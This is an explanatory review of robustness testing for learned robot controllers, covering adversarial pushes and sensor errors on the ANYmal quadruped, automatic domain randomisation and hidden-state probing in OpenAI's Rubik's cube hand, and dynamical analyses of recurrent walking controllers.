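Engineers often test a walking robot by shoving it and watching for failures. To see how well this works, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller in simulation for five minutes each. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with the same forces and could change its sideways speed and turning rate.

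Three of the 100 volunteers made the robot fall. Their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned adversary. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers limited the adversary to five changes a second and withheld the joint measurements, which the volunteers could not see either.

The adversary still had far more practice, since it learned from a very large number of simulated attempts. The result shows that a short session of pushing, the kind of test many robots get, will probably miss the weakness, though an expert with a week to test the robot might find it.

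### Three degrees of error on the competition controller

Shi and colleagues then attacked the competition controller. They wanted to repeat the attack on a real robot, where they could not accurately reproduce the simulated forces on the feet, so they limited the adversary to commands and orientation errors.

With errors of up to 3°, the adversary made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on the physical ANYmal. The researchers stopped the hardware runs before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the same errors down to a maximum of 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and hardware. The simulation therefore matched the hardware on both sides of the threshold, but outcomes at two settings do not give a failure rate.

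If a robot's body is half a metre above the ground, a 3° tilt moves it by only 2.6 centimetres. But the controller runs in a closed loop, so an error that grows and changes direction in time with the robot's steps can do more harm than a constant error of the same size.

Within these limits, adversaries that could change only commands, only orientation estimates or only forces on the feet all failed to make the robot fall, while those that combined any two or all three succeeded. A sideways command may leave the robot with its weight on two legs just as a false tilt reading makes it misplace its next step. A team that tested the controller separately against sensor errors, pushes and sudden commands could have passed it on all three.

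The adversary also used the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge of a step before making it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

### Why domain randomisation misses these failures

The competition controller was vulnerable even though it had trained with domain randomisation, which covers similar disturbances. To test how well such training protects a controller, Shi and colleagues trained one under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then attacked it with learned forces of the same maximum size. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without the random forces, but it still fell.

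Random pushes may miss falls that a learned adversary can find, because a fall may require a rare sequence of pushes. Suppose that a robot falls only after ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of eight directions. If a simulator chooses directions at random, about one ten-push sequence in 1.1 billion will be the right one. The training run that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal covered 147 million time steps, or 34 days of simulated walking. At five pushes a second, that is about 15 million pushes, so the run would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of including the sequence. An adversary can build up the sequence gradually, because its reward rises whenever a push tips the robot a little further.

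In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested controllers trained with domain randomisation for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In simulation, these controllers succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs under random disturbances, but in none under a learned attack with the same limits.

Their adversary also decides when to attack. It pays a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each step on which it interferes, so it maximises

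$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t,$$

where $R_t$ is its reward for destabilising the robot and $b_t$ is 1 if it attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. In one simulated run, it left the robot alone on flat ground and made it fall with a few disturbances as it started to climb a staircase. The timing is useful to an engineer because it points to the part of the task where the controller has least margin.

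### Repairing the controller

Shi and colleagues used their adversary to improve the competition controller. They repeated its training, starting from the existing weights, but gave each simulated robot a 5 per cent chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a policy attacked too often may become overcautious.

The repair had little effect on performance across four kinds of terrain. The average error in following commanded speeds changed by less than 0.01 metres a second, and average joint torque by less than 2 newton metres. In demonstrations on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but stayed up with the new one.

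The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller and raised the limit on orientation errors to 5°. These adversaries failed to make the robot fall, both in simulation and in the real world, even though an operator was also pushing the real robot.

The humanoid study provides more evidence that such training helps on hardware. Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training the controller, then tested each controller on a real G1, with 20 runs per terrain on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The controller trained with domain randomisation completed 64 of its 100 runs, and the one trained against the adversary completed 90. On stairs, completed runs rose from 9 to 17 out of 20. The timing of the attacks during training also mattered. Controllers trained against an adversary that attacked at every step walked worse in undisturbed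 conditions than those trained with domain randomisation.

### A failed attack and the smallest successful one

The failed attacks at 5° do not prove that no failure exists. The zero-sum adversary also failed, but an adversary trained with a different reward made the robot fall. Adversaries that used a single channel failed too, although combining two channels made the robot fall.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some weaknesses. They did not attack the 208 measurements of ground height, and they doubt that their method is the best way to attack so many measurements at once. Each training run tends to converge on one kind of attack. They produced other kinds by changing the weights in the adversary's reward, including one that made the robot's body hit its own front leg and one that overloaded a knee motor.

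In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures, because a hundred similar crashes may reveal only one fault. Their search sorts test cases by how the policy behaves and keeps the worst case of each type. On three simulated tasks, it found more varied faults than an existing testing method without needing more runs.

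Even without a proof, the strength of the disturbance needed to cause a fall can help developers choose between policies. For a policy $\pi$, let $\delta^*(\pi)$ be the smallest limit at which some sequence of disturbances makes it fall. A successful attack at limit $\hat\delta(\pi)$ shows that

$$\delta^*(\pi) \le \hat\delta(\pi).$$

The true minimum may be lower, because a better adversary might succeed with less. The 2° test used a scaled-down version of an attack designed for 3°, and an adversary trained for 2° might have found a different sequence that worked.

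Shi and colleagues compared three controllers by training an adversary against each one. They varied the limit on the adversary's forces during training and gave it the current limit as an input. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. The controller trained without random pushes fell under the weakest forces. The one trained with random pushes fell only under stronger forces, and the one trained further against an adversary fell only under the strongest, with a large improvement on uneven ground.

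Such a ranking is fair only if the adversaries are equally good. Suppose the weakest successful attacks they find use 60 newtons against one policy and 80 against another, but the smallest forces that could make the robot fall are actually 55 and 50. The ranking would put the less robust policy first. Developers can reduce this risk by training several adversaries per policy from different random starts, and by trying every attack on every policy.

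Most recent work still reports performance under disturbances chosen in advance. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) tests a simulated four-legged robot on a fixed grid of disturbances and reports average survival of 77.29 per cent with its own controller and 50.35 per cent with a comparison controller. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 runs of each of four stress tests, such as a 50-newton push or a sudden loss of friction. These figures are easy to reproduce and do not depend on how well an adversary trained. But an average could hide a direction in which the robot always falls, and tests without failures can also miss weaknesses, as they did for the simple ANYmal controller, which had no failures in five times as many trials.

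### How likely are such sequences?

The obvious objection is that no robot will encounter a sequence designed to make it fall. Sensor errors do not depend on which foot is in the air, and operators do not time their commands to coincide with those errors.

To answer part of this, Shi and colleagues walked an ANYmal across a flat indoor floor and compared its estimate of its own orientation with that of a motion-capture system, which tracks the body with external cameras. The largest errors were almost 3°, about the size of those used in the attack. They add that errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground, or when something pushes the robot.

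This is good evidence that the errors are a realistic size, but it does not show how often they occur in a harmful order together with the wrong commands. The measurement therefore only partly supports the researchers' claim that the risk of meeting such a failure is "non-negligible". An analyst could get closer to an estimate by recording errors and commands from working robots, replaying them in simulation and checking how near the robot comes to falling.

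A low probability may also be too high for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each walk for eight hours a day, together they complete about 14 million two-second stretches a day. A sequence with a probability of one in 10 million per stretch would occur more than once a day on average.

Chance matters less if an attacker is trying to make the robot fall. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, treats the ANYmal result as a security problem and suggests that attackers could time their interference by watching the robot's stride on video. They would still have less information than the learned adversary, which received all the inputs that the controller did.

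Shi and colleagues also attacked a hand-designed controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, using false commands and orientation errors within the same limits. It fell in simulation too, so a learned controller's fall under attack is not a reason to prefer an older controller that hasn't been tested in the same way.

### Failure search on production robots

ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, has published a method that looks for dangerous conditions without training an adversary. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how much unsafe behaviour will follow from the robot's current state. Unsafe behaviour here means steep tilting, legs folded close to the body, and thighs or shanks touching the terrain. The robot's training then concentrates on the terrain and random events for which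 the network predicts the worst outcomes.

The 10% of simulated states that the network rated most dangerous led to a collision of the robot's body within two seconds almost seven times as often as the average state did.

The researchers then had physical ANYmal robots cross a step 25 centimetres high, 300 times for each training method. With the new method, a shank hit the step in about 11 per cent of crossings, compared with 29 per cent for a method that favours conditions in which the policy is still improving. But robots trained with the new method scuffed their feet about twice as often. Foot contact was not among the behaviours the network learned to predict, so the training did not target it.

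On a staircase, the robot hit a shank in 33 of 50 trials with the standard policy and in none with the new one. The usual measure, completed climbs, showed almost no difference, with 49 for the standard policy and 50 for the new one. Even after 50 trials without a collision, the new policy's true collision rate could still be about 6 per cent. The method can only choose among conditions that the simulator already offers, so Ovinnikov and colleagues propose active discovery of failure conditions as a next step.

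*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that can also find failures that a simulator misses. The method searches with two systems, the one under test and a proxy such as a simulator. In a robot-arm task, it found some cases where both systems failed and others where only the system under test did. In a task with a four-legged robot, it began with 10 scenarios and selected 20 more. In the failures it found there, the robot came close to a box and stopped because its obstacle avoidance prevented it from continuing.

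## Testing whether a robot hand's policy adapts as it runs

A policy with memory can get better or worse during a single run while its weights stay the same. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) looked for such changes in a policy they had trained at OpenAI to control a five-fingered robot hand. They suspected that the policy inferred the hardware's physical properties within the first few seconds of a run and adjusted to them.

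### What the hand did and how often it succeeded

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of face turns, and the policy only moved the cube. Each of its goals was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the cube to bring another face to the top. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips, the position and orientation of the cube, and the angles of the cube's faces, and adjusted 20 joints. Cameras supplied the cube's position, and in most tests sensors inside the cube supplied the face angles.

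Each physical trial started with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble with a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. This is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. The best policy completed at least half of the 43 moves in 6 of 10 trials. Two of those 6 trials reached all 43 moves, and another reached 42. When cameras also had to supply the face angles, the hand got halfway in 2 of 10 trials and never finished.

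Over the ten trials with the sensor cube, the hand achieved 268 goals and failed at 8, a failure rate of 2.9 per cent per goal. If every goal were equally risky, the chance of completing the sequence would be

$$\left(\frac{268}{276}\right)^{43} \approx 0.28,$$

so a low solving rate is compatible with fairly reliable handling. Ten trials say little about the exact rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 successes in 10 runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

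### Widening the range of simulated physics

Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on roughly 13,000 years of experience, all of it simulated. They used automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which adjusts the range of each physical property during training. In ordinary domain randomisation, a designer fixes these ranges beforehand. In ADR, each range starts as a single value, so the first simulated hands and cubes are all alike.

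In half of the episodes, the algorithm picks one property at random and sets it to one end of its range, while drawing the others as usual. Suppose the cube's width currently varies from 5.5 to 5.9 centimetres. The algorithm sets it to 5.9 and counts how many goals the policy achieves before it drops the cube, runs out of time or reaches 50. After 240 such episodes, the algorithm averages the counts. If the average is 20 or more, it raises the upper end of the range by about 0.3 per cent of the cube's width. If the average is 10 or less, it lowers the upper end by the same amount. Otherwise, it leaves the upper end unchanged. It then clears the results and starts again.

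By the end of training, the width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, around a starting value of 5.7. Widening the range this far takes about 50 net steps, or roughly 12,000 test episodes, at each end. The policy may not be reliable throughout this range, because an average of 20 goals per episode could come from 40 goals in half of the episodes and none in the rest.

ADR improved performance on the real hand. Two policies learned an easier task, turning a solid block, with the same amount of computing, and each had ten physical trials. The policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 goals in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the ADR policy averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

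Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the simulated hand with networks whose weights they drew at random for each episode. Policies trained this way transferred better to other simulated conditions than policies trained against a learned adversary. They attribute this to the greater variety of the random networks' disturbances.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* explains the success of automatic domain randomisation (ADR) by arguing that a network of limited size cannot store a separate behaviour for every combination of properties. If training is varied enough, a policy with memory should instead learn a general procedure for inferring the current properties from what has happened so far and acting accordingly, which the paper calls emergent meta-learning. Because the weights are fixed during a run, the policy must hold whatever it infers in its hidden state. Alternatively, ADR may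 produce a single cautious way of handling cubes that works tolerably for all of them. Such a policy would also transfer well to hardware, so successful transfer is consistent with both explanations.

### Erasing the memory, changing the physics and breaking a joint

To test their explanation, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials that consisted only of flips, up to 50 per trial. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. They calculated these averages only from trials that reached 50 flips. If they had included shorter trials, the average would have improved even if the policy had not, because trials with difficult physics would have counted toward the early flips but not the later ones.

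The speed-up alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because each trial began with the cube in a random position that may have been awkward to grip. The researchers therefore erased the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips, leaving the hand and cube as they were. The next flip took clearly longer, and flip times then fell again, while failures stayed close to zero.

This shows that the memory held something that made the hand faster, but not necessarily information about the hardware. The policy also needs memory to estimate how the cube is moving, because its inputs include positions but no speeds. It could rebuild that estimate in a fraction of a second, so a slowdown lasting several flips would suggest that the policy had lost something that takes longer to infer, such as friction or size.

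In a second experiment, the researchers kept the hidden state and redrew the simulated physics in the middle of a trial. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the hand failed more often than after an erasure. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's actions still suited the old physics. That is plausible, but a sudden change in the cube's size could also loosen the grip, whatever the hidden state contained. Changing the physics and erasing the hidden state together would help to distinguish these explanations, because the erasure should prevent some of the drops if an outdated hidden state causes them.

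The third experiment immobilised a randomly chosen joint. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the hidden state may have become hard to change, or that the hands broken from the start may have done better because they had at least ten more flips to adjust. Comparing the two groups after the same number of flips with the broken joint would help distinguish these explanations.

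Recovery after a change is good behavioural evidence of adaptation, because the policy's actions came to suit the new conditions while its weights stayed the same. The recovery in speed is stronger evidence than the fall in failures, which could partly reflect harder trials ending early. Suppose half the trials have a 10 per cent chance of failure at each flip and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average failure rate starts at 5.5 per cent. After 20 flips, most of the harder trials have ended, and the failure rate among the rest is about 2.2 per cent, even without adaptation.

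All three experiments took place in simulation. The researchers also tested the real hand while it wore a rubber glove, while some of its fingers were strapped together, and while they poked it with a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips in each case, but the researchers did not count failures.

### Reading physical properties from the hidden state

The researchers then looked for the stored information itself. They ran the policy in many simulated environments, recorded its hidden state, and trained a small separate network, often called a probe, to predict from that state whether a property, such as the cube's width, was above or below average. They tested the probe on new environments.

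At the start of a run, the probe did little better than guessing. Within a few seconds, its accuracy rose to over 80 per cent for the cube's width but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy stores more information about the properties that matter most for its task.

Another version of the probe assigned probabilities $p_k$ to eight equal bands of cube width. The uncertainty in its answer is

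$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 3 bits when all eight bands are equally likely. It fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely bands. The probe could therefore recover only a rough estimate of the width. The researchers conclude that the policy stores only what it needs to act optimally, but a probe can show only that at least this much is present. A better one might have found more.

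They also probed four block-turning policies, and the probes were more accurate on policies trained on wider ranges, rising from 68 to 83 per cent. This fits their hypothesis, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which may have improved their memory in other ways.

A successful probe shows that the policy's hidden state contains the information, but doesn't show that the policy uses it. A wider cube holds the fingertips further apart, so any network that receives fingertip positions may carry some information about the cube's width. Analysts could check this by training the same probe on the hidden state of an untrained network that receives the same observations. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the trained policy is little evidence of what the policy learned.

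To show that the policy uses the stored estimate, an analyst has to change the estimate and watch the actions. The analyst could simulate the hand with a narrow cube and with a wide one until both runs reach nearly the same pose, then copy the hidden state from the wide-cube run into the narrow-cube run. If the policy uses the estimate, the fingers should briefly move as they would around a wide cube, then adjust to the narrow one as new observations arrive.

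Copying the state would also copy everything else in memory. A more precise test would shift the hidden state only in the direction that changes the probe's output, and compare the effect with that of equally large shifts in random directions. Akkaya and colleagues did not report such a test, though other researchers have perturbed the hidden states of walking robots' controllers, as the next section describes.

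During training, some designers try to get policies to use such information more. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a humanoid whose policy receives an encoded summary of the simulator's physics. Its developers slightly widened the randomisation so that the policy would make better use of the summary, because a policy does not necessarily use the information it receives.

### Why a short test can mislead

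The hidden state depends on the whole run so far, so the same pose can lead to a safe action after ten seconds and an unsafe one after ten minutes.

On the real hand, Akkaya and colleagues noticed more drops early in a run, presumably because the policy had not yet picked up how the cube moved. They also noticed more after the hand had been stuck on one face for a while, and suspect that the policy had by then "forgotten" about flips because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. They did not count either kind of drop. At the average speeds they measured, the full sequence takes about seven minutes, and a 30-second test would cover only about three goals. Many short tests would therefore include many early drops but few, if any, that happen after the hand has been stuck for a long time.

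Long runs can also go beyond the policy's training. Training episodes ended after 50 goals, so the policy was never trained on the hidden states it would have after 500. Training also normally ended an attempt at a goal after about 64 seconds, while the physical trials allowed 128, so a stuck hand could reach hidden states that were rare or absent in training.

A tester can plot failures against time since the start of the run, include long waits and changes of load, and begin some tests from hidden states saved after hours of operation. Developers could also erase the memory at regular intervals to keep the robot close to the conditions they tested. In the simulated flips, this slowed the hand somewhat but caused few failures. Erasing the memory could be much riskier for a robot in the middle of a step.

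### Adaptation tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has run the broken-joint test on real robots. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one walking policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robot bodies. When they locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they removed the lower legs of a robot, it stepped in place at first, then began to walk with large swings of the thighs. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption. These demonstrations have no success counts, so they show that such recoveries can happen but not how often.

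LocoFormer's memory also carries over from one attempt to the next. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The 3/n bound assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts that share a memory are not. Testers should state whether they cleared the memory between attempts, and should treat it the same way in tests as it will be treated in use.

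Liu and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity during simulated runs of four humanoid bodies. The activity was similar across the bodies at first, then formed a separate cluster for each body within five seconds. As with the hand, this shows that the activity contains information about the body. The clusters might also reflect differences in how the bodies move.

*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) tested adaptation over repeated attempts by robot arms with altered hardware. Its policy failed to grasp on the first attempt but had compensated for the fault in one arm by the second. A comparison policy with a fixed memory window stopped improving after two attempts. New information overwrote the old, so the policy repeated earlier mistakes. Two attempts would have been too few to show this plateau.

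Another approach keeps the estimate of the hardware outside the policy, where people can read it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, added such an estimate to five existing policies for simulated arms, without changing the policies. After each short batch of actions, a separate model works out which command $\nu$ would have produced the observed motion on the original robot. The simplest description of a changed robot relates this to the command $x$ that was actually sent:

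$$\nu = a x + b.$$

If the arm moves only half as far as it should, $a$ is 0.5 and the system roughly doubles the next commands. A heavy load appears as a downward offset $b$ once the arm has picked it up. The system also allows for the possibility that nothing has changed, and it corrects less when the evidence is unclear.

Average success under eleven hidden physical changes rose from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent, and the estimated $a$ reached its true value within four to six batches. The system calculates its commands from this estimate, so no separate experiment is needed here to show that the estimate is used. The comparison with other methods also shows that adaptation can do harm. On a robot that had not changed, all seven other adaptation methods lost more than the 5 percentage points the researchers allowed.

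Researchers have also improved tests that introduce a change partway through a run. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks with identical actions up to a certain moment, then changed something in one run of each pair, such as the camera angle or the target's position. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Because the two runs are the same until that moment, failures that would have happened anyway are not attributed to the change. The benchmark alters the scene, not the robot's physics, but the same design would suit the broken-joint experiment.

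Some methods adapt by changing the weights after release. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports a legged robot that failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram load and all five on oiled plastic. After about 30 minutes of data collection for each condition and further training in a learned simulator, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) covers methods that can update the weights at every time step during operation. Pre-release formal proofs and failure searches then apply only to the initial weights, so a developer who allows such updates needs to repeat the checks or limit how much the weights can change.

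## What happens inside the networks of walking robots

Without access to a walking robot's network, a learned adversary can find the pushes that make the robot fall, but its attacks don't show why one controller recovers from a push that topples another. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in the hidden state of recurrent controllers for a simulated ANYmal, applying methods that neuroscientists use to study movement in primates.

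### One robust controller and one fragile one

Every 20 milliseconds, the controller receives 36 numbers describing the body's motion, the joints and the commanded velocity, and returns a torque for each of 12 motors. Two ordinary layers process the input and pass it to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design. Each of the LSTM's 128 units carries two numbers from one step to the next, so the hidden state has 256 numbers.

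Rush and colleagues trained the controllers with PPO. Training a recurrent network requires calculating how its memory at earlier steps affected later actions. This calculation covers only a limited number of steps because longer calculations can become unstable. They set the limit at 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one controller and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for another. They also pushed the simulated robots at random during training, with forces of up to 0.23 times body weight along each axis.

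They then pushed the finished controllers sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds, with 100 simulated robots at each setting. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from pushes of 3 times body weight to one side and 3.5 to the other. The 4-step controller reliably recovered from pushes of 1.5 and 2.5 times body weight. "Robust" refers to the 16-step controller and "fragile" to the 4-step controller.

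The test was more like the training than the forces alone suggest. The test forces were more than ten times as strong as those in training, which impressed the researchers, but the training pushes lasted a second on average. Over that time, the strongest sideways training push transfers about three quarters as much momentum as a 100-millisecond push of 3 times body weight.

Memory did not always help. The fragile controller recovered less often than a network with no memory. When training included no random pushes, the memoryless network outperformed both recurrent ones.

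### Fixed points and what happens near them

Suppose that a recurrent network's input stays constant at $u$. Its hidden state then follows the rule $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u)$, and a fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the rule maps to itself:

$$h^* = F(h^*, u).$$

A network that starts exactly at a fixed point stays there. To find out what happens nearby, the analyst calculates the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the hidden state on each number one step later. A small deviation $\delta_t$ from the fixed point then changes according to

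$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t.$$

Along certain directions, the matrix multiplies a deviation by a number called an eigenvalue. Over 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for this robot, an eigenvalue of 0.9 reduces a deviation to $0.9^{20}$, about 12 per cent of its original size. An eigenvalue of 1.1 enlarges it about 6.7 times. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which rotate the deviation as well, and their size determines whether it shrinks or grows. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. If some are larger than 1 and others smaller, it is a saddle point, which nearby states approach in some directions and leave in others.

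A network with one unit shows how an unstable point can separate two attractors. If $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. At 0 the eigenvalue is 2, so a state that starts at 0.01 moves away and ends near 0.96, while one that starts at −0.01 ends near −0.96. At ±0.96 the eigenvalue is about 0.17, so small deviations shrink about sixfold at each step.

Rush and colleagues searched for fixed points by starting from many random hidden states and adjusting each until it hardly changed from one step to the next.

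| | Robust controller | Fragile controller |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddle points | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour when told to stand | Stands still | Steps in place |

The fragile controller's attractors also lay further from the centre of the path that its hidden state followed during walking. The researchers link this to the controller's greater activity when they told the robot to stand, and they describe its stepping in place as poorer balance. That is reasonable, but a robot can step in place without falling, and the study does not report the number of falls while standing.

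The comparison covers only one robust network and one fragile one. If the number of saddle points had nothing to do with robustness, the fragile network would still have more of them about half the time, assuming the numbers differed. The result is also a correlation, so looking back only 4 steps during training may have caused both the extra saddle points and the weaker recovery, without either causing the other. A better test would be to train ten or more controllers with each look-back limit, count their fixed points and, before pushing any of them, predict which will fall.

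A more basic difficulty is that a walking robot runs in a closed loop, so its input is never constant, and an unstable direction inside the network may be harmless once the body responds. Let $h$ be a deviation in the hidden state and $y$ a deviation in the robot's lean, and suppose that

$$h_{t+1} = 1.1\,h_t - 0.3\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.3\,h_t + 0.7\,y_t.$$

With the lean held at zero, $h$ grows by 10 per cent a step. When the lean and $h$ can both change, the eigenvalues of the combined system have a magnitude of about 0.93, so all deviations eventually die away. An analyst who examined only the network would have called it unstable. Fixed points can therefore help an analyst decide where to look for a fault, but predicting a fall also requires a model of the body.

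### Shifting the memory of a walking robot

Rush and colleagues also changed the hidden state during walking, an intervention that provides better evidence of cause. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to describe the hidden state's path during walking. In the most important of these directions, the robust controller's path formed a loop, with one circuit for each gait cycle.

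Shifting the hidden state along its direction of travel changed the gait's timing. A shift of the same size at right angles to the path had almost no effect. In both cases, the hidden state returned to its usual loop in less than half a gait cycle.

A stable limit cycle, which is a closed loop that attracts nearby states, behaves this way. The state returns to the loop after a sideways shift, but a shift along the loop moves it to a later or earlier point in the cycle, and nothing restores the old timing. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports the same pattern for recurrent policies across several families of tasks, and treats the loop as a property of the network and its environment together. It attributes the greater robustness of recurrent policies over memoryless ones to the loop's attraction. Rush and colleagues' fragile recurrent controller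 did worse than a memoryless network, so recurrence alone does not guarantee this robustness.

An analyst could compare controllers by measuring how quickly each one's hidden state returns to its loop. The researchers demonstrated this return only on the robust controller, so their experiment does not show whether a slow return is a sign of a fragile one.

### Erasing the memory

In another intervention, Rush and colleagues set the hidden state to zero, and the fragile controllers kept walking. They interpret this as a sign that these controllers rely more on sensors and less on memory, since a network with an empty memory can base a suitable action only on its current observation. This fits the training, in which the algorithm looked back only 80 milliseconds and so did little to reinforce storing information for longer.

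The paper's abstract gives no figures for this result. It also does not specify whether the hidden state stayed at zero or started to refill at the next step, as it did in the robot hand whose memory Akkaya and colleagues erased. A controller can do without its memory only if it still walks while that memory is held at zero. Erasing the memory could be a misleading test before deployment, because the controller that kept walking was worse at recovering from pushes.

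*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The controller has 3,609 recurrent units, labelled after fruit fly neurons. It succeeded in 19 of 21 runs across seven terrains and three speeds. When the researchers cleared its memory before every decision, fifty times a second, it failed all 21 runs, each within 1.3 seconds.

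That is a large effect, but it does not prove that the controller needs information about the past. Its hidden state follows the rule

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h_t W + u_t B + b),$$

where $u_t$ is the processed input, $W$, $B$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\alpha$ lies between about 0.15 and 0.71 depending on the unit. If $h_t$ is always zero, each unit moves only 15 to 71 per cent of the way to the value that its input calls for before the next reset. The motor signals would be distorted even if the memory held nothing useful. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the reset removes the interaction between units as well as the stored state, and claim only that this controller depends on the whole mechanism.

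Their other result may be more useful to someone deciding whether to release a robot. The controller has a separate branch for depth images, but the branch's output was zero in all 37,785 decisions that they logged. Replacing the blank depth image with three other patterns did not change any action at 252 recorded moments. The controller completed 61 of 63 runs on slopes, stairs and rough ground, so its success rate did not reveal that this branch was inactive. From this intervention, engineers can predict that the robot will not use its depth camera to avoid an obstacle, and they can check that prediction. The evidence covers one trained network in simulation, and real depth images might still activate the branch.

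### Freezing units during a push

A gentler way to remove part of a memory is to freeze chosen units at the average value they had during normal walking, as Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) did in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*. This keeps the rest of the network closer to conditions it has operated in before, though the frozen units can no longer respond to anything.

Four ANYmal controllers were trained on flat or varied terrain, with or without random pushes. All four used the 16-step limit, so differences in robustness came from the training conditions. When pushed sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of twice body weight, the flat-ground controller fell almost every time, but the one trained on varied terrain without pushes recovered in 91 per cent of trials. At three times body weight, its recovery rate dropped to 21 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the controller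 trained on varied terrain with pushes.

Rush and colleagues then froze units and pushed the robot in the same trial. Neither a probe nor a recording of the units' activity can show which units help a robot recover. If a robot that normally recovers falls when one group of units is frozen, that group contributes to the recovery. The researchers used this method to identify recurrent units that matter for staying upright. They also traced a quick sideways step, driven by the hips, to the sensor signals that trigger it. To do this, they multiplied each signal by how sensitive the motor output is to it.

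This is stronger causal evidence than a count of fixed points. However, it explains only recoveries and falls that the researchers had already produced. A list of important units also applies only to the network in which they found it, because a second network trained from different random weights will assign its units differently.

### Tangling

In a companion study of a simulated ANYmal, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, examined the shape of the hidden state's path. They used a measure called tangling, which is high when a network passes through two similar states but moves on from them in very different directions. If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\dot{x}_t$ its rate of change, then

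$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\|\dot{x}_t - \dot{x}_{t'}\|^2}{\|x_t - x_{t'}\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $t'$ ranges over all the other recorded times. The constant $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the data's variance and prevents division by zero.

A point that travels round the circle $(\cos t, \sin t)$ has a tangling of about 0.98 everywhere, because positions that are close together also have similar velocities. The figure of eight $(\sin t, \sin 2t)$ has a tangling of 40 at the centre, where it crosses itself, because the point passes through twice per cycle, moving right the first time and left the second. If a recurrent network's state followed such a path, a little noise at the crossing could send it down the wrong branch. The path of the motor commands can cross itself without this danger, because the state of the network that generates them encodes the position in the cycle.

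Rush and colleagues found this pattern in their walking robot. As it walked forwards at 2 metres a second, the memory followed a smooth, nearly circular path, while the 12 torques traced a more tangled figure of eight with sharp turns. The memory's path was also less tangled than that of the torques when the researchers compared opposite movements, such as walking left and right. As they raised the speed from 0.8 to 2 metres a second, the memory's loop stretched and moved to a different region, so the paths for different speeds did not overlap.

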